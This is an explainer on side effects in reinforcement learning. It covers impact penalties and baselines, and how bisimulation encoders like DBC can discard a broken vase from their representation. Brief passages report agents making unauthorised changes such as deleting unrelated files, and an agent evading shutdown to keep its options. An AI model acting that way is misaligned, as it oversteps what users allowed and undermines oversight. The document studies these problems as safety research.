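# Bisimulation, distractor-invariant representations and the detection of side effects

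## What is a side effect, and what must an agent represent to notice one?

In reinforcement learning, a side effect is a change an agent causes in its environment that its task did not require. The usual example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in its direct path. The robot earns reward for reaching the far side quickly, and the reward does not depend on what happens to the vase. Going around the vase would take an extra step, so the robot goes straight ahead and breaks it.

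The example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where the robot is moving a box. The paper argues that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to anything else in it, so the agent may accept a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but rooms also contain electrical sockets, walls and an open-ended list of other things the robot could damage. Banning all irreversible changes would be too strict, because some tasks require them. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette and so must break eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase.

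Side effects also occur outside toy environments. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents built on language models, calls a run a "harmful success" when the agent finishes a harmless task but also does harm, for example by deleting unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorised. Many of these cases came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change made before asking for clarification counted as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

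Side effects were fairly easy to detect in that benchmark because the software recorded every change and the test designers had listed the permitted ones. A robot with a camera can only detect changes that its own perception system retains. Researchers often train that system to discard anything irrelevant to reward, such as moving backgrounds, colours or clouds, so it may also discard a broken vase if the reward doesn't depend on the vase.

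### States, rewards and encoders

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, which for the robot means its own position and the condition of the vase. The agent picks an action $a$. A transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the agent a number. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to fix those probabilities, with no need for the earlier history. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total of

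$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the total. The value $V(s)$ is the discounted total an agent can expect from state $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ in that state and acts well afterwards.

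Outside toy problems, the agent receives an observation instead of the state itself. The observation is typically a camera image made of many thousands of numbers. A learned function called an encoder, written $\phi$, turns the observation into a much shorter code, the representation, which the agent uses to choose its actions. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose code should include the positions of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights but leave out the colour of buildings and the kind of trees along the road. Unnecessary detail in the code slows learning, but if the code omits something the agent needs, the agent can never find the best policy.

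A distractor-invariant representation leaves out distractors, meaning variation in the observation that has no bearing on the task reward. The definition applies regardless of who or what caused the variation. If the shards do not slow the robot down, the difference between an intact vase and a broken one is therefore a distractor, just as a cloud is.

### Penalising change: the choice of baseline

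Since nobody can list every vase in advance, the main line of work on side effects penalises change in general. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent, at each step, the reward

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

The baseline $s'$ is the state used for comparison. The deviation measure $d$ measures how far what happened is from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that distance relative to the task. A suitable $\beta$ should make the penalty for breaking the vase outweigh the step it saves, but still leave breaking the eggs worthwhile. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that this form covers most proposals in the literature, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the field in the same terms.

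The obvious baseline is the starting state: leave the world as you found it. Trouble begins as soon as anything else in the world moves. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such an agent would resist every source of change, including other people's actions. Krakovna and colleagues then tested this in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from square to square. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human while the agent has an unrelated errand. With the starting-state baseline, two of their three deviation measures led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because a world with the sushi eaten differs from the starting state. (The third escaped on a technicality: the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty never varied.)

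An inaction baseline compares the world with how it would have turned out had the agent done nothing from the beginning. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early form that uses the world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the baseline can cause a problem when the agent's job is to rescue a vase from a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the rescued vase counts as a lasting deviation. Under several variants of the penalty, the agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

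To prevent that, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency*. This baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action then incurs its penalty once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a high-rise, skipping its latest action just before the vase lands would not prevent the vase from breaking, so the breakage incurs no penalty. The usual fix is to simulate what happens with and without the action, keeping the agent idle afterward in both cases, and compare the outcomes.

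The repair fails in some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase. The simulation includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, and the agent has no incentive to close the door behind it. The paper went back to the inaction baseline for this reason. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, later said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that none of the current baselines satisfied her. Both inaction baselines also have trouble when doing nothing is harmful. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, the default outcome is a crash, and spilling coffee on the seats does not count as a side effect when compared with that.

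The choice of baseline matters much less for a robot alone in a quiet room. Under each of these baselines, the vase is still standing when the robot takes the step that breaks it, so we only have to decide how large a change that is.

### Two ways to measure the deviation

A simple measure is whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Its fault is that every irreversible act receives the maximum penalty, so that an agent which has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts how much the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if not, or, in the discounted version, $\gamma_r^N$ (in expectation) when the quickest route takes $N$ steps. Then

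$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[\, R(s'; x_i) - R(s; x_i) \,\big]_+ ,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are all the states there are, $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline, and the small plus sign turns any negative difference into zero. In words, it is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

Suppose the robot can stand in three places: the near side of the room, the far side, and a corner on the way around. The vase is intact or broken, which makes six states. From the near side with the vase intact, the robot can eventually reach all six. If it walks straight across, it breaks the vase and can no longer reach the three states with an intact vase, so the undiscounted measure is $3/6 = 0.5$. If it goes by way of the corner, it can still reach all six and the measure is 0. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The straight path takes one step and reduces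 the reward by $0.1 + 0.5\beta$ in total, while the detour takes two steps and reduces it by 0.2, so the robot spares the vase when $\beta$ exceeds 0.2. If the robot could glue the vase together in ten steps, the mended state would have a discounted reachability of 0.35 from the broken one at $\gamma_r = 0.9$, instead of 0, and the penalty would be smaller.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), due to Turner and colleagues, swaps reachable states for achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, none of which has to be what anyone actually wants. For each of them the agent learns $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, its ability to collect that reward after taking action $a$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing,

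$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|, \qquad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing),$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and standing at a window on the far side, and each has a value of 10 if the robot does nothing (the goal values in this example are invented). Walking through the vase lowers the flower goal's value to 0 and raises the window goal's to 11, because the robot is now nearer the window. The penalty is $10 + 1 = 11$, which scales to $11/20 = 0.55$. A step towards the corner might change the values to 9.9 and 10.5, for a scaled penalty of $0.6/20 = 0.03$. At $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.37 for walking through the vase and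 0.02 for the step towards the corner.

The sum includes the gain on the window goal as well as the loss on the flower goal, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute difference with shutdown in mind. An agent that evades being switched off keeps its ability to pursue every goal, which is an increase compared with doing nothing, and a measure of losses alone would not penalize this. However, once the episode ends the agent can collect no auxiliary reward, so the penalty equals the whole scale and a goal worth 1 yields a net reward of $1 - \lambda$. This is negative for $\lambda$ above 1, so the agent never finishes.

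Arbitrary goals may protect a vase because the ability to do one thing in a room tends to go together with the ability to do others. In gridworld experiments, a handful of randomly generated auxiliary rewards was enough. A related proposal from 2020 rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

### Where the encoder enters

Every formula so far takes the state as its input. In the gridworlds, the program gave the agent a complete description of the board. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that an agent in the real world has no such description, and that relative reachability, which averages over all states, makes little sense without one. They object less to AUP, which needs only a value function that the agent can learn from what it observes. But an agent that learns its value functions from camera images will usually learn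 them from the output of an encoder.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe each state by a vector of features $\Phi(s)$ and measure impact as a divergence $D(\Phi(s), \Phi(s'))$ between the actual vector and the baseline's. Their features are fixed in advance, but a learned encoder could be used instead. Suppose the encoder gives the intact and the broken vase the same code when everything else in the room is equal. The divergence between those codes is zero, so the penalty for breaking the vase is also zero, however large its weight $\beta$. The robot may still be penalized for crossing the room, but the penalty is the same whether or not the vase survives.

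In the six-state room, that encoder maps the six states to three codes, one for each place the robot can stand. Even after the vase breaks, the robot can reach every code from every other, so the relative reachability penalty is 0 on both routes. The straight path loses 0.1 in reward and the detour loses 0.2, so the robot breaks the vase on the straight path whether $\beta$ is 0.2 or 200. AUP has the same problem if its auxiliary rewards are functions of the code, because none of them can then depend on the condition of the vase, and its penalty no longer includes the ten points lost on the flower goal.

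Codes that are nearly the same give a softer version of the result. If the deviation measure grows by at most $L$ per unit of distance between codes, then

$$\beta\, d \;\le\; \beta L \,\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert .$$

A designer can compensate for a small gap between codes by raising $\beta$, although this also increases the penalty on everything else the robot does. If the penalty depends only on the code, no value of $\beta$ can compensate for a gap of zero. An auxiliary reward computed from the raw image, or a human who points at the shards, would supply the information missing from the code.

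A code that separates the two vases is necessary for noticing a side effect, but not sufficient. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a robot that scratches a wall and may observe the scratch without knowing that anyone minds. Penalizing change in general is one way to make the robot treat the scratch as undesirable, but the penalty can't make it observe the scratch.

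### Why keeping everything fails too

A penalty computed from the raw image, without the encoder, would also count changes the robot did not cause. When a cloud passes the window, the light on the floor changes, and thousands of pixels differ from the starting state. Under a starting-state baseline, the robot is penalized for that difference, and it will close the blinds if doing so brings a smaller penalty. Amodei and colleagues noted early on that the representation and the distance measure could entirely determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

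An inaction baseline should cancel out the effect of a passing cloud, since clouds pass whether or not the robot moves, but only if the imagined idle world contains the same cloud at the same moment. Suppose that clouds cover the sun half the time and that the simulated baseline draws its weather independently. The light will then differ between the two worlds half the time, whatever the robot does. The resulting penalty favours no action over another on average, but it is useless for detecting side effects, because a change to a vase that occupies a small patch of the image will be hard to find among the false positives. On AXRP, Krakovna described a similar problem with a human who comes in to eat the sushi one time in ten. The baseline should match whether the human actually came in on that occasion, and Krakovna could arrange that only in a simulator, by fixing its random numbers.

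The problem gets worse when the agent's own small movements feed into chaotic processes. If moving an arm eventually alters the weather, a sufficiently detailed comparison will show a large deviation after every action. Lindner and colleagues point out that a heavy penalty then stops the agent from doing anything, while a penalty light enough to allow changes in the weather also allows real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing worlds coarsely, since it matters little, they remark, if the US president's atoms end up slightly to the left. They sort worlds into cells by the values of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat all worlds within a cell as equivalent.

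An encoder is a coarse-graining of this sort, and a change to the vase that leaves the code the same is a change inside a cell. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted millions or billions of variables, as diverse as possible, so that any large disruption would change at least one of them. Training an encoder on one task instead favours keeping only the few variables that the task needs. We also can't use physical size to decide what belongs in the code. Naiff and Goel repeat the argument that a slight shift in the planets' orbits would, after a billion years, displace so much mass that killing every human being would look trivial by comparison.

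In the same interview, Krakovna said the representation should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the human reward function, meaning whatever people would care about. She hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn features such as "vase", and that designers could then define the penalty over those features, but she had not tried it. This seems reasonable for a robot that arranges flowers, but much less so for one that has only had to cross rooms and was rewarded in training for discarding any information that did not help. An encoder can ignore clouds under either standard. It must represent the condition of the vase under Krakovna's standard but can ignore it under the task's, so the designer has to decide which standard to use.

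## What does a bisimulation encoder keep, and what does it discard?

Bisimulation gives the task's standard an exact form. It began in the theory of concurrent programs as a test of whether two systems behave alike, and researchers later extended it to Markov decision processes by adding rewards. Two states are equivalent when no sequence of actions could ever produce a difference in reward between them. An encoder that meets this standard will ignore passing clouds, and it will keep the condition of the vase only if breakage can change the robot's reward. The version that researchers train in practice sometimes discards the vase's condition even when breakage can change the reward.

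### Equivalent states

A bisimulation relation sorts states into groups. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use the standard definition, which sets two conditions on any pair of states $s_i$ and $s_j$ in the same group. For every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s_i,a) = R(s_j,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(G\,|\,s_i,a) = P(G\,|\,s_j,a),$$

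where $P(G|s,a)$ is the probability that the next state falls somewhere in $G$. The same action has to earn the same reward from both states, and it has to lead to each group with the same probability. It need not lead to the same state.

Grouping the intact-vase and broken-vase versions of each place divides the six-state room into three groups. Walking straight across takes one step and ends on the far side, whether the vase breaks on the way or was already broken. Both outcomes belong to the far-side group, so the conditions hold. These groups match the three codes that made the relative reachability penalty zero on both routes.

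The definition allows more than one sorting. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that giving every state its own group trivially satisfies both conditions. Researchers usually want the coarsest sorting, because an agent that knows only its current group can still act optimally, and any finer sorting carries detail the task doesn't require. The coarsest sorting always merges the two vases if the shards don't affect reward.

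### From groups to distances

Groups are all or nothing. If shards cost the robot 0.0001 in reward, the intact and broken rooms fall into different groups, just as they would if shards stopped the robot altogether. An agent that estimates rewards from data will find tiny differences everywhere and end up merging almost nothing. The usual remedy is a distance that grows with the difference in behaviour, the bisimulation metric:

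$$d(s_i,s_j) = \max_{a}\Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big| + c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot|s_i,a),\,P(\cdot|s_j,a);\,d\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second compares where the action leads from each state, and the constant $c$, between 0 and 1, weights the future relative to the present, much like the discount factor. The maximum selects the action for which the two states differ most.

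$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose an action always leads to A from one state, and to A or B with equal probability from another. Half the probability must then move from A to B, so $W_1$ is half of $d(A,B)$.

Since $d$ appears on both sides of the equation, we solve for it iteratively. We set every distance to zero, then repeatedly use the current distances in the right-hand side to compute new ones. Each round shrinks the remaining error to at most $c$ times its previous size, so the distances converge to a single solution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no distance exceeds 1.

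Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that two observations which differ only in exogenous noise, such as clouds, always have distance zero. In each round, the first term is zero because the rewards are the same. After any action, the possible next states can be paired so that each pair differs only in noise. The previous round gave all such pairs a distance of zero, so moving probability between them adds nothing to the distance, and the new distance is also zero.

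### How DBC trains an encoder

Computing bisimulation distances pair by pair is feasible on a small board but not for camera images. Zhang and colleagues instead proposed Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains an encoder so that the distance between two observations' codes matches their bisimulation distance.

They had to give up the maximum over actions. A robot whose actions are joint torques has infinitely many to try for every pair of states. DBC relies on the on-policy bisimulation metric, which compares only what happens under the current policy $\pi$:

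$$d_\pi(s_i,s_j) = \big|r^\pi_i - r^\pi_j\big| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P^\pi(\cdot|s_i),\,P^\pi(\cdot|s_j);\,d_\pi\big).$$

Here $r^\pi_i$ is the average reward from state $s_i$ when the policy chooses the action, and $P^\pi$ is the resulting distribution of next states. The change also had a motive besides computation. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the all-action metric overly pessimistic because it compares two states by their worst-case difference. The paper credits Castro with introducing the on-policy version in 2020.

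Training runs as a loop. The encoder turns the current camera frames into a code of 50 numbers, the policy picks an action from that code, and the program stores the observation, action, reward and next observation in a memory. It then draws 128 stored transitions at random and shuffles a copy of them, so that each transition $i$ gets a random partner $j$. The encoder update reduces the loss

$$J(\phi) = \Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2 .$$

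The distance $\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two codes. The other two terms form the target, which is the difference between the stored rewards plus the discounted difference between the predicted next codes. The bars mean that the program holds the target fixed during the update, so the update can reduce the loss only by moving $z_i$ and $z_j$. Suppose two codes are 0.5 apart, the rewards were 1.0 and 0.8, and the predicted next codes differ by 0.4. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is $0.2 + 0.396 = 0.596$, so the update pushes the codes slightly farther apart.

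The predictions come from a dynamics model $\hat P$, which takes a code and an action and returns a Gaussian distribution over the next code, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each entry. It learns from the squared error between its prediction and the code of the observation that actually followed. Zhang and colleagues chose Gaussians because $W_2$, a variant of the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances, then has a simple formula. With independent entries it is

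$$W_2 = \sqrt{\lVert \mu_i-\mu_j\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \sigma_i-\sigma_j\rVert_2^2}\,.$$

The policy update uses the standard soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm. SAC trains networks called critics to estimate $Q$ from the code, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates while keeping its choices somewhat random. Training also adjusts the encoder to reduce the critics' errors, which is a second way the code can gain information that helps predict reward.

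Nothing in the loop requires the encoder to reproduce the image. Many earlier methods did require this, and an encoder that has to reproduce every image must use part of its code to represent the clouds. It would probably keep the shards as well, because it would have to reproduce them too.

The learned code may not follow the metric closely. Luo and colleagues read the released software and found that it also trains the encoder to predict rewards and its own next code, and that it uses a different distance between codes from the one in the paper. Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* that DBC samples an action independently for each state in a pair, so two copies of the same state may receive different actions and hence different rewards. The estimated distance from a state to itself is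 then above zero on average. An encoder might therefore accidentally keep a trace of a distinction that is irrelevant to reward, but there would be no reason for the size of that trace to match the size of any damage.

### The vase in three cases

Suppose two rooms are identical except that the vase is intact in one and broken in the other, and let $c = 0.9$. The bisimulation distance between them depends on how breakage affects the reward.

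If breakage never affects reward, the distance between a state with the vase intact and the same state with it broken is zero, by the argument Luo and colleagues use for noise. The rewards agree and the next states again differ at most in the vase, so every round of the calculation returns zero. The formula compares the futures of the two states and has no term for how either state arose. If DBC's codes for the two states start 0.4 apart and its dynamics model predicts next codes that are also 0.4 apart, the loss sets a target distance of $0.99 \times 0.4 = 0.396$. A hundred rounds of exact matching would reduce the distance to about 0.15, and it would continue to shrink.

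Now suppose breakage has a price. The owner comes in $k$ steps later, deducts 1 from the robot's reward whatever the robot has done in the meantime, and replaces the vase, so that the rooms are identical from then on. If the owner is already at the door ($k = 0$), the distance is $(1-c)\times 1 = 0.1$. Each further step of delay multiplies it by $c$, which gives

$$d = (1-c)\,c^k .$$

The distance is about 0.035 for a delay of 10 steps and 0.012 for 20. The absolute values mean little, since leaving out the factor $1-c$, as DBC's loss does, would make them ten times larger at the same discount without changing their ratio. A breakage that reduces the robot's reward 20 steps later separates the codes about an eighth as much as one that reduces it by the same amount immediately, and a side-effect penalty proportional to the distance between codes would shrink by the same factor. When $c$ equals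 the discount factor, the distance is exactly proportional to the discounted reward the robot loses. The vase's value to its owner affects the code only through the size and timing of the deduction from the robot's reward.

In the remaining case, the room has a left and a right route to the far side, each one step long. Reaching the far side earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The robot's policy is to always go left. Shards block the right route, so a robot that tries it stays where it is and earns nothing.

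- Under the all-action metric, going left reveals no difference between the rooms. Going right earns 1 in one room and 0 in the other, which contributes 0.1. It also leaves one robot finished and the other still on the near side, where it can earn 1 by going left. Those two situations lie 0.1 apart, so the next-state term adds $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the distance between the rooms is 0.19.
- Under the on-policy metric, the robot goes left in both rooms, collects the same reward and finishes. The distance is 0.

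The robot's present task loses nothing by this. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, however, measure the options an agent has destroyed, and the on-policy metric leaves out options that the policy doesn't use. (In practice the zero would be less clean, because SAC acts partly at random and some attempts at the right-hand route would enter the memory.)

The on-policy metric that DBC uses as its target may drop a blocked route, and it can also keep irrelevant details such as the weather. Luo and colleagues show that it may assign a positive distance to states that differ only in noise, even under an optimal policy. Suppose going left earns 0.9 at once, going right earns 1 a step later, and the discount factor is 0.9, so that both are equally good. A policy that goes left in sunshine and right under cloud is optimal, but its immediate rewards differ with the weather, so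 the sunny and cloudy rooms get different codes. The metric is guaranteed to assign zero distance to such states only if the policy doesn't depend on the noise.

### Causal ancestors and the value bound

Zhang and colleagues prove that a representation built on the bisimulation metric encodes all the causal ancestors of reward, meaning the variables that affect reward directly or through other variables. If shards from a broken vase slow the robot and a slow robot earns less reward, the condition of the vase is an ancestor. In the proof, they change one variable at a time. If that variable is an ancestor, some reward changes, so the distance between the original and changed states can be positive. Otherwise no reward changes, now or later, and the distance is zero.

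The distance in the proof includes a maximum over all actions, but the training method omits this maximum. In the room with two routes, the vase is an ancestor of reward because shards can block a rewarded step, but the on-policy distance is zero. The theorem therefore fits the ideal metric better than it fits DBC's training target. It seems safest to read the theorem as an upper limit, meaning that a perfectly trained encoder keeps at most the ancestors of reward and may keep fewer under a fixed policy.

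A further theorem bounds what the agent loses by merging states. If an encoder puts states within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other into one cluster, the optimal value in the simplified environment differs from the true one by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)} .$$

At $\gamma = c = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2, while earning a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 10. Raising $\gamma$ and $c$ to 0.99 increases the bound to 200, which rules out nothing because the largest possible value is 100. Errors in learning the metric loosen the bound further. If the distances between codes are off by up to $\mathcal{L}$, then $2\mathcal{L}$ is added to $2\epsilon$ in the numerator.

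Even a tight bound would apply only to the task's own value. When the distance between the intact and the broken vase is zero, merging them does not reduce the value achievable on the room-crossing task, but it still removes the distinction that the flower goal from the earlier example depends on.

Zhang and colleagues write that a representation learned for walking should also work for running, because both rewards depend on forward velocity and whatever contributes to it. They say it will not work for picking up objects, because the encoder will have ignored the objects. They tested the first prediction by freezing an encoder trained on walking and training new policies for standing and running on top of it, which worked. A side-effect penalty added after training is in effect a new reward function, and it usually concerns objects, so it faces the same problem as the picking-up task. Freed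 and colleagues still list this limitation for their own method, which came after DBC.

### Video backgrounds and a simulated highway

The first experiments with DBC used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots that learn to walk, run or spin things from images. Zhang and colleagues ran nine of its tasks with plain backgrounds, with coloured circles drifting like gas molecules, and with natural video. On plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images (SLAC) generally did best. When the circles were added, DBC's results stayed about the same while those of the other methods began to fall. With natural video, DBC did substantially better than methods based on reconstruction or on contrasting pairs of images. The paper reports these results as learning curves averaged over ten runs. An encoder trained with the circles also handled natural video that it had not been trained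 on.

To see what the code contained, the researchers averaged the images from ten observations with neighbouring codes. The robot came out crisp and the background blurred, so neighbouring codes shared the robot's pose and little else. This is good evidence that the encoder ignored the background. But the robot could not touch anything in those videos, so the test doesn't show whether the encoder would also ignore something the robot had changed.

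The driving experiment comes closer. In CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, the agent had 1,000 time steps to get as far as possible along a figure-of-eight highway with 20 other moving vehicles. Five roof cameras gave it a 300-degree view. Its reward at each step was

$$r_t = \text{metres of highway progress} \;-\; 10^{-4}\cdot\text{impulse} \;-\; |\text{steer}|,$$

where impulse measures the force of a collision multiplied by its duration, in newton-seconds. After 100,000 training steps, the researchers compared DBC with plain SAC and with DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and future codes.

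| Average over 100 episodes | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (m) | 123.2 | 106.7 | 179.0 |
| Successes (100 m criterion) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Crash intensity | 4604 | 1958 | 2673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

DBC's final performance was 46.8% better than the next best method's, though over only three training runs. It crashed harder than DeepMDP in total, but its crash figure per metre driven was somewhat lower, at about 15 against 18.

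Zhang and colleagues also plotted the learned codes in two dimensions. Observations with an obstacle on the right lay close together, apart from views of clear road, whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. Clouds and the position of the sun made no difference either. The encoder kept obstacles but not their colour because only the obstacles affected reward.

The collision penalty is only part of the reason. At a weight of $10^{-4}$, an impulse of 10,000 newton-seconds cancels the reward for one metre of progress, so stopping a 1,500-kilogram car from 20 metres a second cancels the reward for about three metres. The car loses more reward because it makes no further progress after a crash. Either way, the designers had made obstacles matter to the task, which the room-crossing robot's designers failed to do for the vase. The driver's encoder also discarded distinctions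 that other people would want it to keep. A reward that penalizes collisions by impulse treats hitting a wall and hitting an occupied truck alike if the impulse is the same. A side-effect penalty computed from the encoder's output could reflect the presence of an obstacle, but would have trouble reflecting what the obstacle was.

### When reward is rare

All of this assumes that the agent receives enough reward to tell states apart. In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) show that DBC can fail when it doesn't, a problem they call embedding collapse. If the current policy earns the same reward everywhere, for instance because it has never reached the goal, then setting every on-policy distance to zero solves the equation. The encoder can then give every observation the same code, which discards information about the vase, the walls and the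 robot's own position.

They also worked out how the collapse depends on reward. Write $c_R$ for the weight on the reward difference and $c_T$ for the weight on the next-state term. If transitions are deterministic, the average distance between two states that the policy visits is

$$\frac{c_R}{1-c_T} \times \text{the average difference in reward.}$$

With $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.9$, the average distance is 5 if half the visited states give a reward of 1 and the rest give none. If only one in a hundred gives a reward, two randomly chosen states differ in reward about 2% of the time, and the average distance is about 0.2. Before the robot has found any reward, the average distance is 0. Recovery is difficult because the policy chooses its actions from the code, and a robot that can't tell places apart has little chance of finding the reward that would separate them. The all-action metric doesn't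 have this degenerate solution because it accounts for rewarded actions the policy hasn't tried, but an agent could hardly estimate it from experience that contains no reward.

The codes can also drift apart without limit. If the dynamics model predicts next codes that are further apart than the current ones, the target distance grows. The encoder then spreads the codes to match, and the next predictions are even further apart. This happened to DBC on Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, when the range of rewarded angles was only 1% of its usual size.

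They stop the runaway growth by rescaling any code that falls outside a ball of diameter $\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$, which true bisimulation distances cannot exceed. To counter collapse, they give the agent an extra reward wherever the dynamics model predicts badly. This sends it to unfamiliar places and creates differences in reward where the task supplies none. They also train an inverse dynamics model to predict which action the agent took from two successive codes. A code that is the same everywhere would make this prediction impossible, but the code can still leave out the distractors.

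On the modified Cartpole task, plain SAC succeeded without distractors but failed when the observations included many dimensions of random noise. DBC struggled in both conditions, and the repaired method solved both. On Mountain Car, where reward is even rarer, no method made progress without the exploration reward, and DBC remained unstable when it had that reward but no limit on code size. In an image-based task with sparse reward and video backgrounds, DBC made no progress, while the repaired version learned.

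None of the repairs is designed to keep objects like vases in the code. The exploration reward measures surprise in the code, so breaking a vase that the code omits causes no surprise. The inverse model may also be able to identify the robot's action without the vase, because the robot's own movement usually reveals it. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn more generally that removing information the agent treats as unrelated to its task could lead to "unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios".

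When rewards are rare, the encoder can lose the vase even if it keeps the rest of the code. The distance of 0.035 for a cost ten steps away assumes that the training data contain that cost. If the owner never came in during training, every stored reward would be the same with and without the vase, and the encoder would learn a distance of zero, as if breaking the vase were harmless.

### Methods since DBC

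DBC dates from 2020, and later methods have overtaken it. Bertran and colleagues added it to DrQ, which trains on randomly shifted images, and the score on one ball-catching task with moving backgrounds and a moving camera fell from 311 to 132. When they corrected the sampling so that both members of a pair shared the same random numbers, the score rose to 735. Luo and colleagues compared seven methods across 370 combinations of task and noise and found that DBC consistently did worst. In a November 2026 comparison by Freed and colleagues, DBC averaged 68 points on the Distracting Control Suite, compared with 701 for their own method.

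To isolate the metric's contribution, Luo and colleagues also trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. They then measured how well the encoder's codes separated the robot's state from the noise. Training on the metric filtered out some noise, but training an encoder to predict its own next code filtered out more, and adding the metric to that objective generally didn't help further. The bisimulation metric may therefore have contributed less to DBC's good results in 2020 than the method's name suggests.

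Newer encoders are not necessarily more likely to encode whether the vase is broken. Predicting rewards and the next code restates the two conditions of a bisimulation relation, and a code that omits the vase satisfies both if breakage never affects reward. Some of the other improvements leave the target distance unchanged. For example, *PAMD* (Roh, Bae and Choi, 2026) lets the distance between codes adapt to each pair of states instead of fixing it in advance, which substantially improved several recent methods. If the target distance between the intact and broken vase is zero, a better fit to that target brings their codes closer together. DBC's inaccuracy could accidentally preserve a distinction that doesn't affect reward, and more accurate methods are less likely to do so.

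## What do information-bottleneck agents discard?

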